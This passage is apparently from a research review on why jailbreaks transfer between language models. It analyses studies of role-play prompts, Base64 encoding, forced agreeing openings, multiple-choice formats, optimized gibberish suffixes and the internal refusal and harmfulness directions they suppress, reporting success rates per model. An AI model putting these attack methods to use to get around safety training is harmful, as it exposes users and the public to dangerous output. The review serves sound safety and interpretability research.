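The ChatGPT result is good evidence that training on a target's outputs can improve transfer, but it doesn't show why. The fine-tuned source model was compared with the same kind of model before fine-tuning, so some of the gain might come from any additional fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on replies from a different company's model would be a useful control. If that improved transfer much less, the gain would probably come from resemblance to the particular target. The near-zero gain on Claude could mean that the imitation was poor, that Claude was harder to jailbreak, or that a filter blocked the prompts.

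### Overlap in refusal data

Learning to refuse from the same examples may matter more for jailbreak transfer than giving similar replies to ordinary questions. Models can share these examples when one is trained on another's refusals or when both are trained on the same public safety data. They might then learn the same incomplete rule about what to refuse.

Shah and colleagues' results suggest that imitation can improve transfer without this overlap. They removed refusals from the replies used for fine-tuning, so the source models couldn't learn how the target refused directly from those replies. Angell and colleagues also increased transfer by training on another model's harmless replies alone.

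Some of Meade and colleagues' models offer a partial test of whether shared data is sufficient. Llama 2 7B Chat, its imitation and Saferpaca all started from the same base model, so they had the same architecture and pretraining data. Saferpaca learned to refuse from a few hundred safety examples mixed into a general instruction dataset. Suffixes worked much better on Saferpaca and the imitation than on Llama 2 7B Chat. The three should have been similarly vulnerable if pretraining data largely determined how a model responds to suffixes.

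The imitation model also learned from the chat model's replies, including refusals, but didn't acquire its resistance to jailbreaks. Copying the replies doesn't reproduce everything the original learned, particularly from the replies that raters rejected during preference optimization. So models trained on overlapping refusal data can behave the same way on plain requests but differently on jailbreaks.

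The existing comparisons all varied something besides the overlap in refusal data, such as the amount of safety training or the style of ordinary replies. A cleaner experiment would train several copies of one base model to refuse, using the same method and number of examples, and vary only how many examples each pair of copies shared. If shared refusal data causes transfer, jailbreaks should transfer more often between copies that share more examples.

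### Why transfer can be better in one direction

Jailbreaks often transfer better from one model to another than in the reverse direction, even though similarity between two models is the same both ways. A difference in overall vulnerability is enough to produce this, so the asymmetry doesn't rule out an explanation based on similar behaviour.

Suppose researchers try the same 10,000 jailbreak prompts on two models. Model A answers 2,000 of them, model B answers 200, and 180 work on both. Of the prompts that work on B, 90% also work on A, but of those that work on A, only 9% also work on B. If A and B had nothing in common beyond their success rates, these figures would be 20% and 2%. Transfer is therefore 4.5 times the chance level in both directions. This ratio,

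$$\frac{P(A \cap B)}{P(A)\,P(B)},$$

where *A* and *B* stand for success on each model, is always symmetric when the same pool of prompts is used. It would be a fairer measure of how similarly two models fail than the transfer rate in either direction.

The same reasoning applies to the uneven transfer between Llama 3.2 and Qwen in Ball and colleagues' experiment. But in such experiments, researchers optimize a separate set of prompts for each source model instead of using a common pool. The choice of source model may therefore affect which prompts the search finds, as well as how many of them succeed.

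Research on images suggests that a model's training method, as well as its data, determines which mistakes it makes. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that adversarial examples transfer better when they are made using classifiers trained to resist such examples than when they are made using standard classifiers. One possible explanation is that a resistant classifier relies less on fragile features, so an attacker has to change features that most other classifiers also use.

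If jailbreaks worked the same way across language models, suffixes made on the most resistant models should transfer best. Meade and colleagues' suffixes from preference-optimized models did not transfer best, but many of them barely worked on the models they were made on, so this was hardly a fair test.

### Transfer without known common post-training data

Jailbreaks also transfer between models whose developers aren't known to have used the same post-training data. The suffixes that Zou and colleagues developed on Vicuna worked almost as often on Google's PaLM-2 (31.7%) as on GPT-3.5 (34.3%), even though Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's responses. The rates are hard to compare because PaLM-2 was given eight tries at each request. If the tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of under 5% per try would produce the 31.7%.

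The results for Claude 1 are harder to explain by lineage. Suffixes made only on Vicuna had a success rate of at most 2.6%, but the suffix made on both Vicuna and Guanaco reached 37.6%. Guanaco has no known connection with Claude. Adding it may have helped because a suffix that works on more varied source models is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one model.

Zou and colleagues suggest that some transfer may be expected between any language models trained on similar sources. Large models all learn from web text, which may now include many chatbot conversations, so two developers can have overlapping examples of refusal without either copying the other. This could explain why apparently unrelated models share jailbreaks, but it is hard to test because nobody has a comparably capable model trained on entirely different text.

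Shared training data also explains why there is some transfer, but not why the amount varies so much. Claude 1 and Claude 2 came from the same company and presumably shared much of their training data, yet the suffix made on Vicuna and Guanaco hardly ever worked on Claude 2. Overlap in web text can't account for that difference, though better safety training or a stronger filter could.

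## The case that surface features of the prompt explain transfer

Some jailbreaks may transfer because of what they visibly ask for. A prompt can tell the model to open with an agreeing phrase, answer in a fixed format, play a character, or write in a style that rarely appears in refusal training. Chat models have learned to follow instructions like these, so the same prompt could steer models from different developers away from refusing, even if they share no refusal mechanism.

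Researchers can test whether surface features explain transfer without access to a model's internals, by changing one feature of a prompt at a time. Such tests show that surface features matter a great deal, but a feature that works on one model may have no effect on another.

### Competing objectives and gaps in safety training

Wei and colleagues gave the first systematic version of this explanation in 2023 and proposed two causes.

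They call the first cause competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make the first two goals conflict with the third. For example, it might tell the model to begin its reply with a cheerful, harmless-looking phrase. The model has learned to obey harmless instructions, so it writes the phrase. Refusals rarely follow such phrases in ordinary text, so the model then tends to answer the harmful request.

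The second cause is mismatched generalization, which means that safety training does not cover everything the model can do. For example, a model may learn to read Base64 from web text without ever seeing an example of refusing a request written in it, so it can follow the encoded request instead of refusing.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 kinds of prompt on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing and labelled the replies by hand. The table gives the share of requests that two of the models answered.

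| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 3% | 0% |
| Required opening phrase | 22% | 0% |
| Ban on the usual wording of refusals | 25% | 16% |
| Base64 encoding | 34% | 38% |
| Request hidden among unrelated ones | 44% | 47% |
| Popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| Several features combined | 94% | 81% |

The researchers also tested altered prompts to check that the specific instructions mattered. When they replaced the opening phrase with a neutral greeting, GPT-4 answered 2 requests instead of 7, which could be due to chance. When the prompt encouraged apologies and disclaimers instead of banning them, GPT-4 answered none instead of 8, which is harder to explain by chance.

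The combined prompt also worked on 93% of 317 new requests with one model and 87% with the other, so some surface features carry over between companies. But others don't. Thirteen of the prompts tried on both models got GPT-4 to answer at least a third of the 32 requests. On Claude, six of these also reached a third, two reached only 9%, and five never worked.

Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and Claude refused even a harmless request inside the role-play prompts. Claude was an instruction-following model, so not every such model responds to the role-play cue. The evidence is still consistent with the weaker claim that a cue works on models whose safety training didn't cover it.

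The weaker claim is hard to test because companies rarely publish their refusal data. If a jailbreak transfers, one can say that both companies missed the cue in training, and if it doesn't, one can say that one of them covered it. The claim can predict whether a jailbreak will transfer only if there is independent evidence of what the training contained.

A jailbreak also works only if the model can interpret the prompt. GPT-3.5 answered 97% of requests in the popular role-play but only 3% in Base64, and most of its Base64 replies showed that it couldn't decode the request. This fits the idea that ciphers transfer worse than personas partly because some models can't decode them.

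### Safety training that changes the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mainly affects how replies begin, and calls this shallow safety alignment. If so, prompts that tell the model to begin by agreeing would be especially effective.

They compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the base models that had not received safety training. They gave each pair 330 harmful requests with harmful answers already written, and measured how differently the two models would continue at each token *k* of the answer:

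$$D_k = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big).$$

Here *x* is the request, *y*₍<*k*₎ is the answer so far, and the KL divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every possible next token. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

This matters because the probability of a harmful answer *h* is a product:

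$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_{\le k} \mid x) \times P(h_{>k} \mid x, h_{\le k}).$$

In an invented example, a base model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.5 and, once started, completes it with probability 0.6, for a total of 0.3. Safety training lowers the probability of starting to 0.001 but doesn't change the probability of completing, so the total falls to 0.0006. The model now looks safe, but a prompt that restores the probability of starting to 0.5 brings the total back to 0.3.

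Two experiments by Qi and colleagues fit this explanation. When they began the base Llama model's replies with a standard refusal phrase, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. When they began the chat model's replies with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, 42.1% of its replies were harmful.

Qi and colleagues then trained the chat model further on examples in which a reply starts harmfully and switches to a refusal. When five harmful tokens were supplied as the start of the reply, the rate of harmful replies fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. The success rate of optimized suffixes also fell, from 36.5% to 18.4% on one set of requests and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another. The extra training included ordinary refusals too, which might account for some of the gain. But suffixes do seem to exploit the model's weakness after the opening of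 a reply, as expected, since they are optimized to make the reply start by agreeing.

Later work mostly accepts the finding and looks for causes and remedies. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes shallow training to models' tendency to stay consistent with what they have already written, and predicts weaknesses beyond the opening of a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the template tokens that normally start a reply and inserted them in the middle of harmful replies. At those tokens, the model's activations distinguished harmful from harmless content, more clearly the longer the reply had run. The model therefore still has information about harm after it begins to comply.

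The depth of safety alignment also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) nearly tripled the suppression of unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 of a reply, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment of the request before it answers. If developers adopt such methods, prompts that work by getting the model to start its reply by agreeing should transfer less often.

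Many companies' models could share the weakness of shallow training, since their training methods are similar. But shallow training doesn't explain which prompts transfer. Qi and colleagues demonstrated it in two models, yet one of them, Llama 2 7B Chat, resisted nearly all the suffixes that Meade and colleagues transferred to it. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), misleading text at the start of the model's reply raised harmful output by 41.4% when models answered quickly and 34.6% when they reasoned first, whereas attacks at the end of the prompt failed. Shallow training thus better explains what happens once a model starts to comply than how one prompt gets several models to start.

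### Styles and answer formats

Ordinary style choices can also affect refusal. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni et al., 2025) compared 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks with and without phrases that only set the form of the answer, such as a request for a list. Of 36 models, 32 answered more of the requests when the phrase was present. The effect was largest in Mistral models and small or even reversed in Gemma and Llama models.

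One problem with this comparison is that removing the phrase can leave only a topic, with no request to answer. But the effect also appeared in a separate experiment that added style phrases, so the missing request is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Say It Differently* (2025) reports that changing only the tone raised jailbreak success rates across several model families, in some cases by more than 50 percentage points.

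Xiao and colleagues also tested where the effect comes from by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on harmless instructions that all asked for a list, or all asked for a poem. The model became more vulnerable to harmful requests in the same style. In a larger version with poems, the attack success rate rose by 39 percentage points. Adding safety examples in mixed styles cut the rise to 17 points, and writing the safety examples as requests for poems removed it.

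This is the best evidence for the weaker claim about coverage, because the researchers controlled the training data instead of having to infer it. It also shows that surface features and shared data partly overlap as explanations. A request for a list may get past two companies' models because both models learned from many harmless list requests and few harmful ones.

Answer formats can have still larger effects. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful requests as multiple-choice questions in which every option was harmful. They tested 14 models on 300 questions in Chinese and English. On average, the share of English replies with concrete harmful content rose from 5.0% for the open question to 51.7% when the prompt required the model to choose an option and explain why. Adding an option to refuse reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero for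 several of the more capable models.

But the same formats had very different effects on different models. The highest success rate in English was 4.3% for GPT-5 and 96.7% for DeepSeek V3.2. Adding instructions didn't always raise the success rate. When the prompt also demanded a concrete procedure, success on Qwen3-Max fell from 65.7% to 20.3% on the Chinese questions.

The content of the question mattered too. Claude Sonnet 4 reached at most 5.7% on the human-written Chinese questions, but 99.7% on a set GPT-5 wrote for the same formats. Chen and colleagues suggest that the generated questions may have been less direct or closer to the boundary of what models refuse. The format alone would therefore be a poor predictor of whether Claude answered.

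### How forcing a single letter affects refusal

Chen and colleagues measured only outputs. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) examined what happens inside two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, when a prompt demands a one-letter answer. They used WMDP, a public benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. For comparison, they also asked each question in open-ended form, without the options, eight or ten times.

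Llama refused open-ended questions in about 10% of repeated runs, and Qwen in about 1%. When the questions came with answer options and an instruction to output only a letter, both models almost never refused, even on questions they usually refused in open-ended form. They also answered those questions correctly about as often as the rest. This is a milder failure than most jailbreaks because a single letter reveals far less than a full answer.

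The instruction to give only a letter triggered the drop in refusals. The test used 154 questions that Llama usually refused when they were open-ended. When the prompt included the question and answer options without that instruction, the probability that Llama's reply opened like a refusal was about 0.5. Adding the instruction cut this to about 0.05. Telling the model that the question was multiple-choice, without restricting the answer to a letter, had much less effect. Three wordings of the instruction gave similar results, as did placing it in the system message or the user's message.

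The researchers then measured the cosine between Llama's activations and its refusal direction at layer 11, where the direction was clearest:

| Prompt | Cosine with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Clearly harmful requests | 0.34 |
| Usually refused questions, asked openly | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| The same questions, one-letter answer | 0.035 to 0.038 |
| Harmless requests | 0.03 |

With the letter format, hazardous questions looked almost harmless along this direction, much as harmful requests did when Arditi and colleagues added a gibberish suffix in Qwen 1.8B. A plain instruction about answer format can have the same internal effect as the gibberish. This connects the surface explanation to the internal one, because the instruction may work by lowering the refusal signal.

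Epifantsev and colleagues also tried to show what suppresses refusal by disabling the ten attention heads that contributed most to choosing a letter. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a refusal-like opening rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers changed little. If the lost probability had spread evenly over all other tokens, the refusal opening would have reached only about 0.012, so the heads seem to suppress refusal in particular. The model still usually gave a letter.

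This account doesn't explain why the refusal signal was already low at layer 11. The disabled heads are in layers 24 to 31, and later layers can't affect earlier ones while the model processes a prompt, so something else must have weakened the signal first. Part of the drop may also come from the measure, cosine similarity, which falls when a prompt adds activity in other directions, even if the component along the refusal direction stays the same.

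The results for Qwen were much weaker. The letter instruction changed its answers in the same way, but its cosines were close to zero in both formats, and disabling the letter heads didn't bring refusals back. Qwen refused so few questions that the comparison used only 67. The two models therefore respond alike to the cue, but only the Llama results are good evidence that it works by lowering the refusal signal.

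### Can surface features explain gibberish?

Optimized suffixes are the hardest case for this explanation because they contain no instruction that a person can read. One answer is that a model may still respond to them as it would to a readable instruction.

A version of this idea predates the work on jailbreaking chat models. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) studied strings that made GPT-2, a small model from 2019, produce racist text. They proposed that such a string acts like a vector near the text it was optimized to produce. When they averaged the model's final-layer vectors for each sentence and projected them into fewer dimensions, the strings lay close to racist sentences and further from most other text. But they studied only a few strings, and two of these also lay close to sentences arguing the opposite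 of their target text. GPT-2 had no safety training, so these results can't explain how a suffix overcomes refusal.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, tested the idea on safety-trained models. Using only harmless examples, they optimized suffixes to make models reply point by point or as a poem. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the point-by-point suffix produced the intended form for 87% of harmless prompts and got answers to 67.8% of harmful ones. The poem suffix produced poems for 88% of harmless prompts but got no answers to harmful ones.

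A suffix can therefore defeat refusal just by carrying an ordinary instruction about format. But the poem suffix shows that a model may follow a cue reliably and still refuse. Some suffixes optimized on harmful examples also made harmless replies repetitive or similar to programming lessons, although others had no visible effect of this kind. Each model had its own suffix, so these results concern transfer between requests, not between models.

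Suffixes must do more than covertly ask the model to start by agreeing. In Zou and colleagues' tests, a readable instruction to do so worked far less often on GPT-3.5 than the suffixes did. When Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied the agreeing opening themselves, most jailbreaks still needed the suffix to affect the template tokens. The small effect of similarity in meaning between requests suggests that the way suffixes work depends little on the topic.

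If suffixes relied on cues that every model understands, they should also transfer about as well as readable prompts. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared suffixes with PAIR, a method in which a language model repeatedly revises a readable prompt. Both attacks used Llama 2 7B Chat as the source model. The table shows how many of 520 harmful requests did not receive a stock refusal.

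| Target model | Suffixes | Readable prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 1.4% | 56.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7% | 67.3% |
| Vicuna 13B | 92.3% | 79.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.1% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4 | 27.2% | 85.6% |
| o1-preview | 43.3% | 72.1% |

The readable prompts transferred far more evenly, as the surface explanation predicts. But many of the replies counted as successes probably contained little harmful content. On a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful), replies to the readable prompts averaged only 1.52 on Llama 2 13B and 1.89 on Vicuna, where replies to suffixes averaged 3.23.

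Lin and colleagues think suffixes transfer badly because they depend on the source model's probability distribution. To test this, they removed parts of a prompt one at a time and measured how much the model's judgment of the request's intent changed. In their main example, the suffix accounted for 63% of the total influence in the source model but only 35% in Llama 2 13B. Swapping the suffix's two halves lowered its influence in the source model to 40%. A suffix whose effect depends on exact word order is unlikely to work through a simple cue that any model would respond to.

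Dependence on the source model can't explain all the results in the table, though. Llama 2 13B Chat is the source model's closest relative and should be among the easiest targets, yet the suffixes almost never worked on it. How strongly each target resists seems to matter more. The success of the paper's own method is also hard to explain by surface features. The method lightly rewords a request without adding a role, a format or a demand, yet it avoided stock refusals for at least 93% of requests on all six models. Under a stricter check, its success rate on GPT-4 fell from 97.7% to 63.6%, which is still high for a prompt with no obvious cue.

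### Predicting success and explaining it

The claim that surface features predict which jailbreaks succeed is easily confused with the claim that they make internal explanations unnecessary.

Surface features of the prompt partly explain transfer. Within one model, adding or removing a feature often changes a jailbreak's success rate greatly. Across models, the same feature predicts success much less accurately; one role-play prompt worked on 75% of requests in GPT-4 and none in Claude. Predicting transfer more accurately also requires information about the target model, either its safety training or how the prompt affects its internal processing.

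The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Let *C* be a cue such as the letter instruction, *R* the strength of the refusal signal and *Y* whether the model refuses. If the cue works entirely by changing the signal, then once we know the signal, the cue tells us nothing more:

$$P(Y \mid C, R) = P(Y \mid R).$$

If the cue works only by changing the signal, the two are steps in one explanation. If models with the same signal strength still refuse less often when the cue is present, the cue must also work in some other way. Either could be true of a cue that predicts jailbreak success perfectly, so better prediction from the prompt's text can't show which is right.

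Restoring the refusal signal while keeping the letter instruction in the prompt could settle the question, as it could for suffixes. Classifiers trained to predict jailbreak success from activations give less direct evidence, because they can detect the cue itself. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) describes studies that traced safety behaviour in Llama models to about 50 attention heads. This suggests other places to intervene if the refusal direction captures only part of the effect.

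## Do different jailbreaks act on the same mechanism within one model?

If jailbreaks get past refusal in several ways inside one model, their success on other models doesn't show that the models share a single mechanism. A role-play might transfer for one reason and a gibberish suffix for another. Researchers can check whether jailbreaks work in different ways by comparing many kinds in the same model, which is easier than comparing models because all the activations are in the same space.

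To refuse a request because it is harmful, a model has to represent the harm and then turn that representation into a signal that produces a refusal. A jailbreak could interfere with either step, or it could leave both intact and still get an answer, for example by adding an instruction to comply that outweighs the refusal signal. The evidence suggests that jailbreaks differ in which step they interfere with, but that most of them leave the refusal signal weak.

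### Vectors for different kinds of jailbreak

The most direct evidence for a common mechanism comes from *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026), which tested 26 kinds of jailbreak on seven models, using 352 harmful requests. Four models were fairly easy to jailbreak (Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B), while the other three, all Llama models, resisted most of the prompts.

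For each kind of jailbreak that worked on a model, they computed a jailbreak vector, which is the average change that the jailbreak makes to the activations at the end of a request:

$$\mathbf{v}_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{t \in D}\big(\mathbf{a}'_j(t) - \mathbf{a}(t)\big).$$

Here **a**(*t*) is the activation on request *t* alone, **a**′ⱼ(*t*) is the activation on the same request with jailbreak *j*, and *D* is a set of 282 requests. The activations come from a layer near the middle of the model.

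In the four easier models, these vectors pointed in fairly similar directions, with average cosines between 0.49 and 0.66. They were much less similar to two comparison vectors, one from translating the requests into Italian, which didn't jailbreak the models, and one representing happiness.

The researchers then tested whether the vector from one kind of jailbreak could stop another kind. They collected up to 20 successful prompts of each kind and subtracted each vector in turn from the activations at every token. The table shows how many of these jailbreaks still worked on average.

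| Model | After subtracting a jailbreak vector | After subtracting the vector without its harmfulness part | After subtracting a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 35.4% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1% | 35.4% | 57.2% |

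The vector from optimized suffixes stopped every jailbreak in the sample on both Vicuna models and Qwen, although the other jailbreaks were readable prompts with no obvious similarity to the gibberish suffixes. Adding jailbreak vectors to plain harmful requests also made models answer them far more often than adding a random vector did.

However, one vector can stop many jailbreaks even if they work in different ways. Arditi and colleagues made models refuse harmless questions by adding the refusal direction, so a strong enough push towards refusal should stop almost any jailbreak. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery extracted a direction by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones, and most of the jailbreak vectors point away from it. Subtracting one of these vectors therefore pushes the model towards treating the prompt as harmful, however the jailbreak works.

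The third column of the table helps to test this. The researchers removed the component along their harmfulness direction from each jailbreak vector and repeated the experiment. The vectors became much less effective in every model except MPT, so much of their power did come from this component. But they still stopped more jailbreaks than random vectors did in all seven models. (The results for Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B are identical, including their standard deviations, even though the samples differed, so one of them may be a copying error.)

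The vectors also remained almost as similar to each other after this removal, so they share something besides harmfulness. Part of the similarity may just reflect the presence of extra text, since each vector compares a bare request with a prompt that adds text to it. Comparing them with the Italian and happiness vectors doesn't rule this out, because neither of those involves adding text to a request. Harmless requests inside the same jailbreak prompts would be a better control.

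The size of the drop in the harmfulness signal also did not match how often each jailbreak succeeded. Prompts that asked for a poem lowered the signal more than most other jailbreaks did, but succeeded on only 30% to 63% of requests in the four models that were easier to jailbreak. One persona prompt succeeded on 96% of requests in Qwen while lowering the signal only a little. In MPT, the jailbreaks lowered the signal much less than in the other models. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery conclude that suppressing harmfulness is a central mechanism in most of the models but not the only one.

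### Probes that fail on unfamiliar jailbreaks

Experiments with probes give less support to a common mechanism. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations. If all jailbreaks succeed for the same internal reason, a probe trained to predict success on some kinds of jailbreak should also work on other kinds.

To test whether different jailbreaks act on the same mechanism, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests in five open models. They trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed from the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On new examples of attacks included in their training, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in three models and at least 70% of the time in the other two. Half of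 the examples were successful jailbreaks, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The researchers then took the ten most successful attacks, trained probes on nine of them at a time, and tested each probe on the tenth. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The exception was Ministral 8B, whose probes transferred consistently better to new attacks. According to the paper, this model had no explicit safety fine-tuning.

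Kirch and colleagues interpret the failures as evidence that different jailbreaks exploit different features. But a probe can also fail because it learned to recognize the attack instead of the reason for success. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of prompts from two attacks, one that succeeds 90% of the time and one that succeeds 10% of the time. A probe that only identifies which attack was used will be right 90% of the time. It will be useless for predicting whether a third attack succeeds, even if all three work by lowering the same refusal signal.

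A new attack might also shift the activations of successful and failed prompts by the same amount. The probe could then rank them correctly but put nearly all of them on the same side of its threshold. Checking the ranking as well as the accuracy would distinguish this from a failure to find a common feature. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that universal features might exist in a form that their probes don't capture.

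They also used the probes to change the activations directly. Small neural networks, which can detect non-linear patterns, guided these changes better than linear probes did. The best version nearly doubled the rate at which models answered harmful requests, which shows that the features the probes found affect whether a model complies. But the test used 100 plain requests, so it doesn't show that different jailbreaks rely on different features.

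These results are compatible with those from jailbreak vectors. Two jailbreaks can produce activations different enough that a probe trained on one fails on the other, and pushing the activations towards refusal can still stop both.

### Which jailbreaks hide the harm?

Zhao and colleagues also used their separation of harmfulness from refusal to examine successful jailbreaks in Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. For each prompt, they calculated how much closer the activations at the end of the request were to those of harmful requests than to those of harmless ones, averaged over all *L* layers:

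$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(\mathbf{h}^{l}, \boldsymbol{\mu}^{l}_{\text{harmful}}\big) - \cos\big(\mathbf{h}^{l}, \boldsymbol{\mu}^{l}_{\text{harmless}}\big)\Big].$$

Here **h**ˡ is the activation at layer *l*, and each **μ** is the average for one group of requests. A positive score means the model represents the prompt as more like a harmful request. They computed a refusal score the same way at the end of the template.

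Optimized suffixes and jailbreak templates generally made the refusal score negative, but often left the harmfulness score positive. Persuasive rewordings sometimes made the harmfulness score negative too. The researchers also used the harmfulness score as a detector, which shows what share of successful jailbreaks each model still represented as harmful.

| Successful jailbreaks | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
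|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized suffixes | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Jailbreak templates | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Persuasive rewordings | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |

In Llama 2, suffixes and persuasive rewordings evidently work differently. A suffix leaves the model's representation of harm in place but prevents the refusal signal that would normally follow, while a persuasive rewording often makes the request look harmless to the model. The pattern varies by model. Templates hid the harm in nearly half of the successful cases in Qwen2 but in none in the other two models.

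The scores are imperfect evidence. A persuasive rewording can make a request less harmful, and a low score would then be accurate. Unusual text might also raise the score whether or not the request is harmful, which would exaggerate the results for suffixes. The detector correctly classified 78.5% to 100% of harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, so it doesn't label everything harmful, but those requests were ordinary text. Adding the same suffixes to harmless requests would better test whether unusual text raises the score.

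Even so, other evidence suggests that models can recognize harm without refusing. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples of compliance, the models began to answer harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores hardly changed. The researchers also found that harmfulness directions varied more than refusal directions across categories of harm, such as violence and fraud. This would make sense if models represent many kinds of harm separately but use much the same signal to refuse all of them.

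### Features upstream of refusal

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different tool, the sparse autoencoder, in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can often interpret individual features, for example as a response to words about weapons.

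The study covered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven categories of harmful request, the researchers found a small set of features that mattered for refusal. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in all seven sets, and the researchers labelled these "refusal features". They labelled the features specific to some categories "harm features".

To test whether harm features drive refusal features, the researchers set the harm features to negative values. The activity of the refusal features at the end of the chat template fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% when they changed random features instead. The probability that the reply would start with "I", as most refusals do, also fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama. The harm features therefore act before the refusal features and help trigger refusal.

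Yeo and colleagues next used a dataset of harmful requests reworded to seem innocent. They had another language model rewrite each one as an openly harmful request, and kept only the cases where the model refused the open version. The table shows how much less active the two groups of features were in the disguised version.

| | Refusal features | Harm features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, jailbreak succeeded | 73% | 49% |
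| Gemma, jailbreak failed | 18% | 30% |
| Llama, jailbreak succeeded | 40% | 10% |
| Llama, jailbreak failed | 10% | 5% |

In both models, successful jailbreaks coincided with a large drop in the refusal features. The harm features changed little in Llama but fell by about half in Gemma. So the same disguise may hide the harm in Gemma but mainly weaken the step from harm to refusal in Llama. But most of the drop in Gemma's harm features occurred at the chat-template tokens, where refusal is also strongest, so these features may partly represent refusal.

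Gibberish suffixes didn't work on either model, so the study also tested readable suffixes that reframe the request, for example as fiction. These reduced the activity of the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama.

Yeo and colleagues considered only features closely aligned with the usual refusal direction, which made them more likely to find a single mechanism. They would have missed any jailbreak that works through features that point in other directions. Their results support a common last step for the jailbreaks they tested, but can't show that it is the only one.

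### Two findings about suffixes that seem to conflict

The distinction between harmfulness and refusal helps explain a disagreement between earlier studies. Arditi and colleagues found that a suffix reduced activation along the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B to about the level for harmless requests. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) had found that Vicuna could still distinguish harmful from harmless instructions when they came with a jailbreak. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery point out that the Vicuna result came from one model and two kinds of jailbreak.

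Zhao and colleagues' results resolve most of the conflict. They found that suffixes reduce refusal but leave the model's representation of harmfulness largely intact, which fits with Arditi and colleagues' direction because that direction mainly represents refusal.

The findings could also be compatible for a simpler reason: a jailbreak may weaken a model's representation of harm while the model can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose harmful requests normally score 5 on a harmfulness direction and harmless ones score 1. If a jailbreak lowers the harmful score to 3, a threshold of 2 still separates the two groups. This can't by itself account for the suffix in Qwen 1.8B, because there the signal fell almost to the harmless level.

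One result that still doesn't fit well is Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery's finding that jailbreaks lowered their harmfulness signal most in Vicuna 13B, which belongs to the same family as the model in the earlier study. They checked their harmfulness direction by showing that adding it caused refusals, but adding a pure refusal direction would do the same. When they averaged over all the tokens of the request instead of using only its end, the drops were smaller in every model except MPT. So the direction they first used may represent refusal as well as harm. Measuring Zhao and colleagues' two directions in Vicuna and Qwen 1.8B, with the same suffixes in both models, would test this more directly.

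### More than one refusal direction

The evidence so far suggests that jailbreaks may start in different ways but usually end by lowering one refusal signal, though that last step could have several parts. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimization instead of by subtracting averages. Their method adjusts a random vector until it passes the usual ablation and addition tests, while minimizing how much ablation changes replies to harmless requests.

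They found whole regions of directions that pass these tests. They describe each region as a cone, made from perpendicular vectors **b**₁ to **b**ₙ:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i \mathbf{b}_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{\mathbf{0}\}.$$

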